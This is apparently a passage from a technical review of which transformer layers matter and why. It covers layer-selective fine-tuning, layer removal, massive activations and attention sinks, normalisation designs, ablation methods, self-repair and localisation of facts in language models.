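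Pang and colleagues justify the cosine score by showing that it ranks layers similarly to the average squared gradient of their weights. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 in absolute value across all four models. Squared gradients were highest near the input, fell with depth, and rose again in the last layers. The method therefore tends to train the two ends of the model and freeze much of the middle, which is close to the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues recommend. Both groups report better results than with LoRA applied to every layer.

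Other methods combine several signals. Pang and colleagues describe Layer Card as considering how much each layer contributes to the task, how well it trains and how much computation it takes to train. The computation depends on which layers are trained as well as how many, because the backward pass can stop at the lowest trained layer. When Ogawa and colleagues trained half the layers of RoBERTa, fine-tuning was about 1.1 times faster if that half included the first layers and almost 1.4 times faster if it did not.

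### Why the best depth differs

Depending on the experiment, the best layers to train were the early ones, the middle ones, the late ones or those at both ends. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments trained layers to solve different problems.

The tasks differ partly in how much the model has to learn. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that can already produce many of the right answers, and a small adjustment in one place can make them more likely. But the model has no knowledge of an invented capital city, so training has to link the city's name to the country well enough for the model to produce it even when the prompt is paraphrased. Training eight layers with LoRA achieved this for only about half of the facts.

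A layer's position also limits what information it can use and how much it can influence. An early layer has little context, but every later layer can use what it adds. If it makes "daxel" look like "bird", the frozen layers can process it as they would "bird". A late layer has the context gathered by earlier layers, but few layers remain to use its output. Middle layers have some of both advantages, which would suit reasoning, where a correction must depend on the problem and still affect later steps. This account fits most of the Llama results, but it doesn't explain why Qwen learned new words better in its late layers, unless Qwen's layers divide the work differently.

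Which layers are best to train also depends on the training method and the goal. A zeroth-order method favours the layer where changes to the weights affect the loss most, whereas backpropagation can use layers with much weaker effects. Pang and colleagues reward a choice of layers for preserving old abilities, while Zhang and colleagues reward it only for learning the new task, so the best layers for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

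Some of the disagreement also comes from where researchers draw the boundaries between groups of layers. Wu and colleagues divided their model at the midpoint, so half of the middle layers counted as shallow and half as deep. If layers 10 to 13 were the most useful, training the shallow half would work better than training the deep half, even if the layers nearest the input had no advantage.

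## Why early layers matter so much and deep layers so little

Before training, the layers of a transformer differ only in their random weights and their position in the stack. Several explanations for their unequal importance therefore start from position, the way models normalise the residual stream, or patterns that training produces in every model, whatever its later use.

### How far a change travels

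A layer's position determines how many later layers process what it adds. Abbes and colleagues express this in a first-order expansion, which extends the Taylor estimate of the damage from a bypass. For a model with n layers, and with the sign written out, the rise in loss from bypassing layer l is approximately

ΔL ≈ −g · (I + J_(n−1)) … (I + J_(l+1)) f_l(h_(l−1))

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final stream. J_k is the Jacobian of layer k, a matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input alters what the layer adds to the stream. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, which passes the change on unaltered.

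With two layers after layer 0, the product expands to

f_0 + J_1 f_0 + J_2 f_0 + J_2 J_1 f_0

The first term reaches the output directly, the middle two go through one later layer, and the last goes through both. Each further layer doubles the number of terms. In a 32-layer model, the output of layer 0 reaches the end by 2^31 routes, or about 2.1 billion, and the output of layer 31 by only one. (Veit, Wilber and Belongie counted complete paths from input to output, and that count is the same for every layer, because a late layer has more routes leading into it.)

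More routes do not necessarily produce a larger effect, because the terms in the expansion can cancel. If every later layer removed a tenth of any disturbance, less than 4 per cent of a disturbance at layer 0 would remain after 31 layers. Abbes and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can amplify, suppress, rotate or cancel a change. The expansion therefore describes only a tendency, and a late layer could still be the most necessary one.

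The expansion also does not explain why necessity falls so abruptly after the first layers. The output of layer 0 passes through only three more layers than the output of layer 3, yet layer 0 alone accounts for more than half of the total necessity in Llama-3.1-8B. Mamba models have skip connections too, but much less of their necessity is in layer 0. Because the expansion is a first-order estimate, it is least reliable for the layers whose removal destroys the model.

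### Massive activations and attention sinks

A more specific explanation is that, in most models, one or two early feed-forward sublayers add very large values to a few entries of the vector for a text's first token. The resulting entries, called massive activations, can be more than a thousand times as large as ordinary ones.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how a feed-forward network produces them. The network computes two linear functions of its input, puts one of them through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results. For the tokens in question, the non-linear function changes almost nothing, and the two linear functions respond to nearly the same direction. Each affected entry k of the output is then approximately

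λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the normalised input, s is a direction that all the affected entries share, and λ_k is a very large number. Doubling the alignment between x and s quadruples the output. Most tokens have almost no alignment with s, so they get no massive activation.

The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards s. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks are the main exceptions, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

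Later sublayers typically add a hundredth to a thousandth as much to these entries, so the massive activations persist through most of the model. Near the output, one or a few sublayers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

Normalisation turns such a vector into something nearly constant. For example, dividing the vector (1000, 1, −2, 3) by its root mean square gives about (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.006). A different token's vector, (1000, −3, 1, 2), becomes almost the same. Later attention sublayers therefore receive practically the same input from the first token, whatever word it is, and many heads learn to attend to it, making it an attention sink.

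A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing to contribute. The head can then put its weight on the first token, from which attention copies almost nothing.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed how much depends on a single sublayer. In Llama 3 8B, they set the output of the layer-0 feed-forward network to zero at the first token only. Normally, 85 to 100 per cent of the heads in a layer give this token at least 30 per cent of their attention on average. After the change, no head in any layer did. The token's vector, normally at least a hundred times as long as the others, stayed within about twice their length.

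Some models build up their massive activations in more than one sublayer. Qwen2 7B does so in layers 3 and 4, and the small model Pythia 410M does so in layer 0 and again in layers 5 to 7. In such models, zeroing the output at one stage only weakened the effect.

### How much of the collapse this explains

Removing an early layer could ruin a model if it also removes the attention sink, because every later layer would then operate on attention patterns that did not occur in training. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' figures cover attention and vector lengths, not how much worse the model predicts text.

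*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear at one layer, number 7 in the study's plots. The researchers kept that layer but, from there on, set some or all entries of the first token's vector to zero before it entered each attention sublayer. The table gives accuracy for a version they had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

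| Test | Intact | All entries zeroed | All zeroed during fine-tuning too | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.8% | 27.7% | 52.4% | 25% |
| PIQA | 80.3% | 49.4% | 77.2% | 50% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.7% | 29.7% | 85.1% | 25% |
| MathQA | 37.3% | 20.9% | 34.5% | 20% |
| StrategyQA | 64.2% | 61.8% | 62.1% | 50% |

Without the first token's vector, the model did little better than chance on four of the five tests, much like a model that has lost an early layer. Zeroing 70 per cent of the vector's entries did no harm on average, so a partial vector is enough. Fine-tuning the model with the vector's entries zeroed restored most of its accuracy. The vector therefore probably contains little that the tests require, and the intact model needs it mainly because the other layers were trained with it present.

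However, a version fine-tuned on mathematics lost little accuracy. Its score on GSM8K stayed at about 20 per cent, and its score on MATH500 fell only from 43.0 to 38.3 per cent. The reason for the difference is unclear, but these results show that losing the first token's vector does not always cause a collapse.

Another test of the explanation is whether the layers that create massive activations are also the ones a model cannot lose. The table lists where Sun et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. found these layers, alongside results from the removal experiments in earlier sections.

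| Model | Massive activations begin in | Removal does the most damage at |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | layer 1 | layers 0 and 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 0 | layers 0 and 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | layer 6 | layer 0 (loss); layers 6, 23 and 35 (written mathematics) |

In every case, the layer that creates massive activations is among the critical ones. In Qwen3-8B this is layer 6, so its importance on GSM8K may have nothing to do with mathematics. Layer 35 is one of the two layers that cancel the massive activations, but that cannot be why the model needs it, because it is the last layer and nothing it does at the first token can affect predictions at later tokens.

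The match is incomplete, because each model also has a critical layer that does not create massive activations. In Qwen3-8B, bypassing layer 0 raises the loss far more than bypassing any other layer, but massive activations first appear at layer 6. Bypassing layer 0 might still prevent them by leaving the first token's vector without the right alignment when it reaches layer 6. Or the damage might come from the other tokens, which also lose what layer 0 adds. Bypassing layer 0 at every token except the first would help distinguish these explanations. If the model still collapsed, the loss of massive activations could not be the main cause.

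Models do not need massive activations to work well. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models of varying design from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each sublayer reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Attention sinks remained almost as common. Controlling each head's output with a gate that depends on the current token removed both massive activations and sinks without raising perplexity much. The dependence on one early sublayer therefore seems to be a by-product of the usual design rather than a requirement of language modelling.

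### Why so much attention is redundant

Attention sinks may also help explain why models can lose so many attention sublayers from the middle of the stack. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues locate the sinks mainly between about 20 and 85 per cent of a model's depth. If most heads in a sublayer attend to a token that adds almost nothing to their output, removing that sublayer should change little.

*Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of sublayer in Llama 2 13B by removing attention, feed-forward networks or both from the last third of the layers, without retraining the model.

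| Removed from the last third | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.6% | 82.1% | 55.4% |
| Attention | 55.6% | 80.1% | 51.3% |
| Feed-forward networks | 41.6% | 56.9% | 53.4% |
| Both | 37.8% | 46.8% | 51.8% |

On ARC and HellaSwag, removing the model's late attention layers hurt performance far less than removing its late feed-forward networks. On MMLU, removing the attention layers hurt slightly more. The claim that attention is redundant therefore fits most such tests, but not all.

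Later work found the same in newer and larger models. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the attention sublayers from Llama 3 70B, which made the model 43.4 per cent faster and reduced its performance by only 1.8 per cent. Removing feed-forward networks caused performance to collapse.

He and colleagues found redundant attention even in randomly initialised models. Such a model has no abilities to lose, so redundancy here presumably means that attention barely changes the residual stream. Attention sinks that develop in training cannot explain this redundancy. He and colleagues name three causes: attention concentrates on few tokens, the vectors of different tokens become too similar, and attention adds little.

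Untrained attention might add little because a head with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly across tokens, and averaging independent vectors cancels most of their content. For example, the average of 100 independent vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1. A feed-forward network processes one token at a time, so it doesn't lose content this way.

*Leveraging redundancy in attention with Reuse Transformers* (2021) compared a six-layer BERT trained on Wikipedia with one trained on random data. The similarity between layers' attention patterns depended mostly on the training data, and the paper attributes the redundancy to training on language. This appears to conflict with the newer study, which measured the size of the vectors attention adds rather than the similarity of its patterns. But whether layers attend to the same tokens does not determine how large their additions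 are, so architecture could make the additions small while training makes the patterns alike.

Random initialisation is also the same at every depth. It may explain why a typical attention sublayer is dispensable, but it does not explain why attention in layer 0 is one of the cornerstones that Llama 3 cannot do without.

### Why the stream grows

The most common explanation for why deep layers matter so little is where models apply normalisation. Nearly all current models use pre-layer normalisation (pre-LN), which normalises only the copy of the residual stream that enters each sublayer, so the stream itself can keep growing.

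Suppose that each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so l of them add up to a vector of length √l. Leaving the embedding aside, layer l then changes the stream by

1/√l

of its length. Layer 4 changes it by a half and layer 64 by an eighth. Their cosine scores would be about 0.106 and 0.008, so the deeper layer would look nearly 14 times less important although both add equally long vectors.

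The growth of the residual stream also reduces each layer's effect on later ones, until deep layers hardly affect one another. Normalisation divides the stream by its norm, so when the norm is eight times as large, the same change to the stream alters a layer's input only an eighth as much. In the expansion above, J_k therefore shrinks with depth, and the factor I + J_k approaches I.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) links this design to how little the deep layers contribute. According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026), gradients in a pre-LN model flow mainly through the skip connections, so deeper layers contribute less and less to training and extra depth brings smaller gains.

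A layer could compensate by adding longer vectors. But Csordás, Manning and Potts point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) that this takes larger weights, and most training includes weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

Measurements in Llama 3.1 70B show that growth of the residual stream only partly explains why deep layers matter so little. The size of the layers' additions relative to the stream stayed roughly constant through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention. If the additions were random vectors, their relative size would decline smoothly.

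Through much of the first half of the model, the additions also tended to point against the stream, which erases some of its content. In the second half, they tended to point along it, which further lowers the cosine scores of deep layers. The architecture alone gives no reason for a switch in the middle, so training must have produced it.

### Changing the normalisation

If pre-LN is responsible for the unequal layers, a different design should change which layers a model can lose. The original transformer normalised the stream itself after each sublayer, an arrangement called post-LN. Chen and Wei propose a variant called KEEL. With x for the stream and F for a sublayer, the three designs are

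- pre-LN: x + F(norm(x))
- post-LN: norm(x + F(x))
- KEEL: norm(αx + F(norm(x)))

Post-LN keeps the stream at a steady length, but deep post-LN models are hard to train. If x and F(x) are equally long and at right angles, their sum is √2 times as long as x, so normalising it shrinks the gradient along the skip connection by a factor of √2. Over 64 sublayers, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. KEEL avoids this by setting α, the multiplier on x, to the number of sublayers, so the gradient shrinks by less than 1 per cent over all 64.

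Chen and Wei trained a pre-LN model and a KEEL model on the same 250 billion tokens, then removed one sublayer at a time and measured perplexity. They also removed single layers from two 80-layer pre-LN models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the later layers, the damage from removal grew with depth in all four models. By this measure, the layers just after the first are the most dispensable, and deep layers matter more the closer they are to the output.

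This contradicts the usual view that deep layers are useless, but it fits the earlier finding that removing mostly middle layers from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity less than removing deep ones. That view rests largely on multiple-choice tests and on cosine scores, which tend to fall as the residual stream grows.

Removing a shallow sublayer did more damage in KEEL than in the pre-LN model, which Chen and Wei take as a sign that KEEL makes better use of its shallow part. But if stream growth mainly handicaps deep layers, the damage from removing deep sublayers should have changed most.

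KEEL's benchmark scores better support the idea that pre-LN wastes depth. Its average lead over pre-LN on 14 benchmarks was 1.7 points with 64 sublayers, 1.2 with 128 and 3.8 with 512. The lead was 3.0 points with 1,024 sublayers, but at that depth KEEL also trained at a higher learning rate, which the pre-LN model could not tolerate.

The results also make it unlikely that massive activations are the only reason models collapse without their first layer. KEEL normalises the stream after every sublayer except the first, so the first token's vector should not be able to grow hundreds of times longer than the others. Yet Chen and Wei describe the first layers as exceptionally critical and make no exception for KEEL. KEEL could still have attention sinks, which do not require massive activations.

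### Whether deep layers compute anything new

Deep layers could matter for predicting the next token and still contribute little to the reasoning behind it. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten GSM8K problems and measuring how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' additions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's output about as much. The late layers seem to adjust the prediction without building on one another's results.

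In a second experiment, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and looked for effects at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. Part of the reason is that attention in each layer reads the streams of other tokens as they are at that depth. In an 80-layer model, what layer 10 adds can therefore reach later tokens through 69 layers, while what layer 70 adds can reach them only through the last nine.

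These tests used fixed text. When a model writes its own answer, removing a late layer can make one token wrong, and that error can spoil the rest of the solution. Deep layers can therefore have almost no direct effect on later tokens and still be necessary for written mathematics.

Csordás and colleagues also applied the output head to the stream after each layer. The predictions began to approach the final ones at about the middle of the model, where the layers' additions shrink and change direction. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next token. This would explain why removing deep layers does little harm to multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on exact probabilities.

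Harder problems did not seem to make the model use more of its depth. The researchers calculated the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens, weighting each layer by its influence. This average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used only 20 examples for each level, so they could have missed a small shift.

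Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48, to find out whether extra layers perform new kinds of computation. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the small model would correspond roughly to layer 24 of the large one. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

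That inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same next token, so their streams should correspond at both ends whatever happens in between. A new computation could also occupy a small part of the stream and barely affect the map's overall error.

The training objective may partly explain how models use their depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on mathematics problems, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. The second group used more of its layers when processing the answer. The researchers suggest that a model that must also predict questions uses capacity on unpredictable text. They examined only four examples this way, so the result is worth following up but doesn't establish a cause.

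A particular deep layer can still be indispensable. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, loses most of its ability in mathematics without layer 23 of its 28. The explanations above don't account for this, because if late layers only make small, independent adjustments, losing any one of them should do limited harm.

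## Whether an important layer has a special function

Qwen-2.5-7B loses most of its ability in mathematics without layer 23, but this doesn't show that layer 23 does the mathematics. To conclude that a layer performs a task because removing it harms that task, we have to assume that the harm comes from losing what the layer contributes, not from a disturbance that the removal causes in later layers. We also have to assume that the task needs this contribution more than other tasks do, and that no other layer makes a similar one. To conclude that a layer has no function because removing it does no harm, we have to assume that nothing else in the model makes up for the loss.

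### What takes the place of a missing layer

When a researcher disables part of a model, later layers still receive some value in place of its output. A bypass gives them zero, which can introduce false information as well as remove the true information. Suppose a component adds 11 to one coordinate of the stream if a sentence is about one person and 9 if it is about several. A later layer subtracts 10, so +1 means one person and −1 means several. If the component's output is replaced with 0, the result is −10, a stronger signal for "several" than any that occurred in training.

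Researchers use several other replacements. The table shows what each would do in this example.

| Type of ablation | Replacement for the component's output | Result in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (for a whole layer, a bypass) | 0 | −10 |
| Mean | its average over many texts | about 0 |
| Resampled | its output for another text, chosen at random | +1 or −1, often wrong |
| Counterfactual | its output for a similar text that lacks the relevant information | depends on the text |
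| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | probably about 0 |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". They find the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction for text x, M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and L measures the difference. No replacement that ignores the text can do less damage than the best constant, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, and none of them does less than the best one. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal ablation all remove all the information the component provides about the text, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation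 must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. About nine tenths of the damage from setting a typical component to zero was therefore spoofing. The components were attention heads and feed-forward networks, and the task was narrow, so the share could be quite different for whole layers of larger models.

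The ablation method also affects which components look important. Counterfactual ablation limits spoofing by using a very similar text, and its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found that reducing a model to the components needed for one task meant keeping more of them if the rest were set to zero than if the rest were set to their average outputs.

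Bypassing a layer is still the right test for a developer who plans to delete it, because the smaller model will also run without it, though optimal ablation is a better test of what the layer does. However, optimal ablation assigns zero importance to a component that adds the same vector whatever the text, even if the model collapses without that component, because replacing its output with that vector changes nothing. Massive activations are nearly constant in this way, so comparing a bypass with optimal ablation at the first token could show how much of an early layer's importance comes from supplying a fixed value.

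### Self-repair

An ablation can also make a layer look less important than it is. A layer's direct effect on a token's score is how much the score would change if the layer's output were removed but all later layers still added what they normally add. An ablation measures the total effect, which includes how the later layers respond to the removal. One would expect the total effect to be larger than the direct effect, because removing a layer also disrupts the layers after it.

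McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating a layer often lowered the answer's score by less than the layer had directly added to it. They used 1,209 prompts about facts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and replaced the output of one attention sublayer at a time with its output for other prompts. In their examples, the attention in a later layer then contributed more to the answer than before. Late feed-forward networks, which often lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so ablating a layer there that directly adds 1 point to the right answer would lower its score by only about 0.3 points.

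Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair involves no other component taking over. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If r is the stream's length before the ablation divided by its length after, then

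change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head directly contributes 0.5 of it, and r is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation alone makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

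Another part of the repair occurs because later layers stop cancelling the removed layer's output. If one layer adds 1 to a token's score and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no layer has taken over the missing function. A small total effect could therefore come from a real backup, a change in scale, or the loss of a contribution that the model was already mostly cancelling.

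Cancellation is common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, the two vectors tended to point partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. For vectors of equal length, this means that each layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one added. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The opposition develops during pre-training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent.

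When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Bypassing a layer in these models therefore also changes what the next layer does, and the measured damage comes from both changes.

### Functions that every task needs

A layer may also supply something that all tasks require. Without layer 0, Llama 3 fails at nearly every task, including mathematics. A researcher who tested only mathematics could wrongly conclude that the layer specializes in mathematics.

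Such a layer can still have a specific function, and the best evidence for one concerns layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. A tokeniser often splits a word into pieces, which the model has to recombine. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that are normally a single token. They compared, two layers before the end of the model, the residual stream at the last piece with the stream for the intact word. The pieces "po" and "or" produced a vector very similar to that of "poor" (cosine similarity 0.91), while "err" and "or" did not produce one like that of "error" (0.48).

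To find where the pieces are joined, they copied the output of one component from a successful case into a failed one. If copying a component's output into "err" + "or" makes the stream resemble "poor", that component carried the information about "po". They used two kinds of pairs:

| Component copied in layer 1 | Pairs with the same last piece | Pairs with the same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% | 1% |
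| Feed-forward network | at most 28% | 53% |

The figures measure how far the copied output moved the stream from the failed case towards the successful word. Attention brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Attention in layer 1 also carries information between separate words, but its effect there was only 6.2 per cent on a comparable measure, against 50.8 per cent for split words.

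This computation is specific and can be located, though layer 1 does only part of it. Setting that layer's feed-forward output to zero lowered the similarity only from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in layer 0 caused comparable damage. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The steps were spread over one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which most recent models use, and over five to ten layers in models with an older encoding method. The finding also does not explain why Llama-2-7B collapses without layer 1, because that layer also creates the model's massive activations.

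### Double dissociation

Researchers need at least two tasks and two layers to tell a special function from a general one. They can then look for a double dissociation, an idea from the study of brain injuries, in which damage to layer A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while damage to layer B does the reverse. Removing layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B harms mathematics much more than trivia, but if mathematics is more fragile, many kinds of damage would do the same. If removing another layer ruined trivia and spared mathematics, that fragility could not explain both results.

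Nepal and colleagues found no such second layer. There is also no known counterpart to layer 14 of OLMo, which matters for mathematics but hardly for programming, or to the early attention of Falcon-H1, which matters more for MMLU than for HellaSwag.

The closest result from removing layers comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the last two layers mainly harms summarising and removing certain middle layers mainly harms mathematics. However, the researchers healed the model only after removing the last two layers, and healing may have restored some of its mathematical ability. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the last layers also did not mainly harm summarising. Repeating both removals in Llama, with and without healing, would be an easy test of whether the two sets of layers really affect different tasks.

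Two other results are double dissociations, but they concern different questions. In four of five models, training early layers worked better than training late ones for new word meanings, and the reverse was true for new facts. This shows where fine-tuning can most easily add new information, which is not necessarily where the model processes what it already knows. The second result, in the table from Busigin and Pinter, is a dissociation between the attention and the feed-forward network of one layer. It is the clearest of all these results, but it separates two steps of a single process rather than two layers.

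Even with a perfect double dissociation, knowing which tasks suffer when a layer is removed gives only a clue to what the layer computes. If Llama's last two layers turn out to matter for summaries and not for mathematics, they might affect how the model ends a sentence rather than how it condenses a text.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

If certain layers served to store a particular fact, editing those layers should be the best way to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could reproduce.

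They located each fact by causal tracing. Given a prompt that asks which city the Space Needle is in, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward networks at one token, and measure how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

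If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. A large effect means these layers carry much of the information about the fact. The location varied from fact to fact, and many facts appeared outside the layers that editing methods normally change.

Next, they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying several layers. A fact's tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6 (counting from 1), the usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

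That last comparison is a harsh test of tracing because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held in a second model, on a second set of facts, and when the researchers located facts by setting parts of the model to zero.

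They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Because each layer adds to the same stream, a strong enough edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They found this explanation puzzling because earlier work suggested that rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, which would mean that it should matter where information enters the stream. Later experiments, described below, found that middle layers tolerate a good deal of rearrangement, which makes the explanation less puzzling.

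In other later work, Li and Janson report that optimal ablation identifies the components involved in recalling facts better than previous methods do. But knowing more accurately where information normally flows does not necessarily make it easier to predict where a change will work.

### Stages of processing

The evidence for specialisation is stronger for large groups of layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, but otherwise the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. According to the abstract of the revised paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, changes to the early and final layers did the most harm. Lad and colleagues combined these results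 with measurements of attention and individual neurons to propose four stages of processing.

| Stage | Proposed role | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | joins nearby tokens into words and names | early attention goes mostly to the last few tokens |
| Feature engineering | builds up information about the context | the stream contains more information, but the prediction barely advances |
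| Prediction ensembling | turns this information into likely next tokens | neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | removes what is no longer needed and adjusts confidence | neurons that lower probabilities are densest in the final layers |

Most of this evidence shows where certain patterns occur but doesn't show what the model would lose without them. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and have fuzzy boundaries, and that averages over many tokens can hide differences between kinds of token. The last stage also varies between model families. Swapping the final two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact.

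Newer work supports parts of the scheme. Busigin and Pinter showed the first stage directly by moving information from one case to another. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines the next-token prediction, which fits the last two stages. Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that vectors from middle layers often work better than those from the last layer as input for other tasks, such as classifying texts. This fits a middle stage rich in general information, although the layers where that information is available may not be the ones that produced it.

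In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the middle layers turn particular words into abstract relations. They gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words. They trained a simple classifier on one set of words to recognise the pattern from what a layer adds to the stream, then tested it on the other set. It worked best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. They call this a double dissociation, but it is based on comparing two kinds of information in the stream, not on damaging two layers.

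They also removed single layers while models solved GSM8K problems, either throughout or only while the model read the prompt. In the second case, the layer works normally once the model starts to write, so any effect must come from information the layer did not store at the prompt's tokens. Removing middle layers had the largest effect in both cases. This agrees with the earlier finding that skipping a late layer at some tokens hardly affects later tokens.

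However, Zhang and colleagues measured how much removing a layer changes what later layers add, relative to the normal size of what they add. If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the removal, the change has a length of 3 and the normal vector a length of 5, so the effect is 0.6. Such a change may or may not alter the answer. In Qwen3-8B, bypassing layer 0 raises the loss far more than bypassing any middle layer, yet Zhang and colleagues report larger disturbances from the middle layers.

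Removing the attention heads that most strongly combined information with other heads lowered GSM8K accuracy faster than removing heads at random. This supports the idea that those heads matter for mathematics, but without the same experiment on a task that needs no reasoning, it can't show that they matter for reasoning in particular.

### Middle layers out of order

If every middle layer had its own job in a fixed sequence, rearranging them should be disastrous. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) rearranged the middle layers of Llama-2-7B without retraining it. The title compares layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, each adding a few strokes. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

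1. giving all the middle layers the same input, averaging their results, and feeding the average back in, three times in all
2. running the middle layers in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. giving them all the same input and averaging the results only once
5. skipping them
6. replacing them all with copies of the layer at the centre

As the researchers changed more layers, performance fell gradually in every case but the last, where it quickly dropped to chance. Running the layers in reverse order worked better than leaving them out, so they must add something useful even when their inputs come from the wrong layers. This suggests that the middle layers represent information in a common form.

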